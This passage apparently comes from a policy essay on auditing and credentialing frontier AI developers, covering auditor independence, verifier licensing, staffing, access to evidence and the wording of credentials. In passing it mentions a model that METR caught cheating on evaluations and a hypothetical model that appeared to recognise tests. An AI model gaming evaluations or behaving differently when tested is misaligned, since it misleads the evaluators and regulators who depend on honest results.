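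There is good evidence that audits work better when the audited company does not choose the auditor or pay it directly. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat used to choose and pay their own pollution auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, describes an experiment in which some factories had auditors who were assigned at random, paid from a central fund and subject to checks on their readings. Those auditors reported more honestly, and the factories they audited polluted less. An issuer of AI credentials could likewise charge developers a fee and assign the evaluators itself. Checking the evaluators' work would be harder than in Gujarat, because a second team can remeasure a chimney's emissions more easily than a model's danger.

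Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent verification, supports the FRONTIER Act because competition could lead verifiers to improve their methods, and the government could revoke the licence of one whose work failed. But catastrophes are too rare to expose bad verifiers quickly. If a careless verifier approved ten models a year, each with a 2% chance of causing a disaster, there would be a 36% chance of no disaster after five years (0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36). Near misses would provide more information if developers reported them.

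### Staff and access

MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* points out that Illinois has left auditors roughly a year and a half to build the necessary expertise before 2028. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, says that California, too, needs to strengthen its evaluation and assessment ecosystem. Developers, government institutes and private auditors all need the same few specialists. Strict independence rules could shrink the supply further, since many of the people who know frontier models best have worked for the companies that build them.

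*National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, an opinion piece by Amuse on X, warns that a shortage of assessors could delay developers as effectively as a ban. But the number of teams needed may be manageable. If there were ten frontier runs a year and each took one team 12 weeks to assess, they would require 120 team-weeks. Three teams, each working 48 weeks a year, could supply 144. Two teams could supply only 96, so the queue would grow every year.

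Specialists also need to see the evidence. The Illinois bill gives auditors all the materials they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of published documents, but lets a developer require them to read the files at its office and restrict note-taking and copying. These restrictions protect trade secrets and make theft harder. They also make it difficult for a second expert to check the auditor's reasoning, and QinetiQ's approval of the Nimrod safety case shows why that check is needed.

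### How quickly a finding goes out of date

Annual audits are slow for this industry. A developer could complete three 100-day training runs between audits, and could also modify a finished model.

The FRONTIER Act covers some of these changes. The bill would treat releasing the model's files, letting customers train the model further or adding a feature as a substantial modification if the change called for a new risk assessment. The Commerce Department would write the detailed criteria. Under the Illinois bill, a developer would explain in its own framework how it decides when a model has changed enough to need new disclosures. An issuer should not give a credential holder similar control over when its credential expires.

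Verification methods also go out of date. The FRONTIER Act would require the government to revoke a verifier's licence if new technology made its methods obsolete. A legislature would then have to decide whether developers the verifier had already approved could continue their runs. Canceling every approval at once might stop several lawful runs, so the issuer could give each developer a short time to get a new assessment, unless it saw a specific danger.

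### An imperfect specialist or a provider

A specialist with these weaknesses can still be a better judge than a cloud company. If 10 of 100 developers are unsafe, a specialist that catches 60% of the unsafe ones and wrongly refuses 10% of the safe ones would refuse 6 unsafe developers and 9 safe ones. Of the developers it approved, 4.7% would be unsafe. A provider with the weak reviewers from the earlier liability example, who flag 55% of unsafe customers and 45% of safe ones, would refuse 5 or 6 unsafe developers and about 40 safe ones. Of those it approved, 8.3% would be unsafe.

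The figures are invented, and nobody has measured how often AI evaluators are right about catastrophic risk. But specialists have some advantages that don't depend on the figures. METR noticed that GPT-5.6 Sol was cheating and could work out how much this mattered. A provider that received only the final score would have had no reason to doubt it. A specialist can also demand another test, compare developers and learn from mistakes across the whole industry.

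The comparison assumes that everyone else behaves as before. If developers, customers and legislators drop other precautions because of the credential, the four unsafe developers that get through may each do more harm. The specialist has reduced their number from ten to four, so the benefit would disappear if each did two and a half times as much harm. The Nimrod review gives some reason to worry about this, because a finished safety case can make people stop looking for hazards.

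### What a credential could truthfully certify now

When the developer orders its 30,000 chips, the model doesn't exist yet, so an issuer can certify only what it has been able to examine. It could confirm the developer's identity, the size and location of the run, and the date inspectors checked security against a named standard. It could also report that an independent auditor found the developer had followed its published framework when building its previous model. Each of these statements is limited but checkable.

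For a finished model, an evaluator could truthfully write something like this: "Between March 2 and April 10, 2028, we tested version 12 with its refusals switched off. No result exceeded the danger thresholds the regulator published in January. We did not assess protection against theft, and the model appeared to recognize some tests. This finding expires on October 10, or earlier if the developer gives the model new tools."

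A legislature could reasonably decide that such a finding is enough for a developer to receive compute. The decision would rest on how much risk the public should accept, because the tests can't establish that the model is safe. The credential should therefore be called something like "evaluation completed" or "run authorized" rather than "safety certificate".
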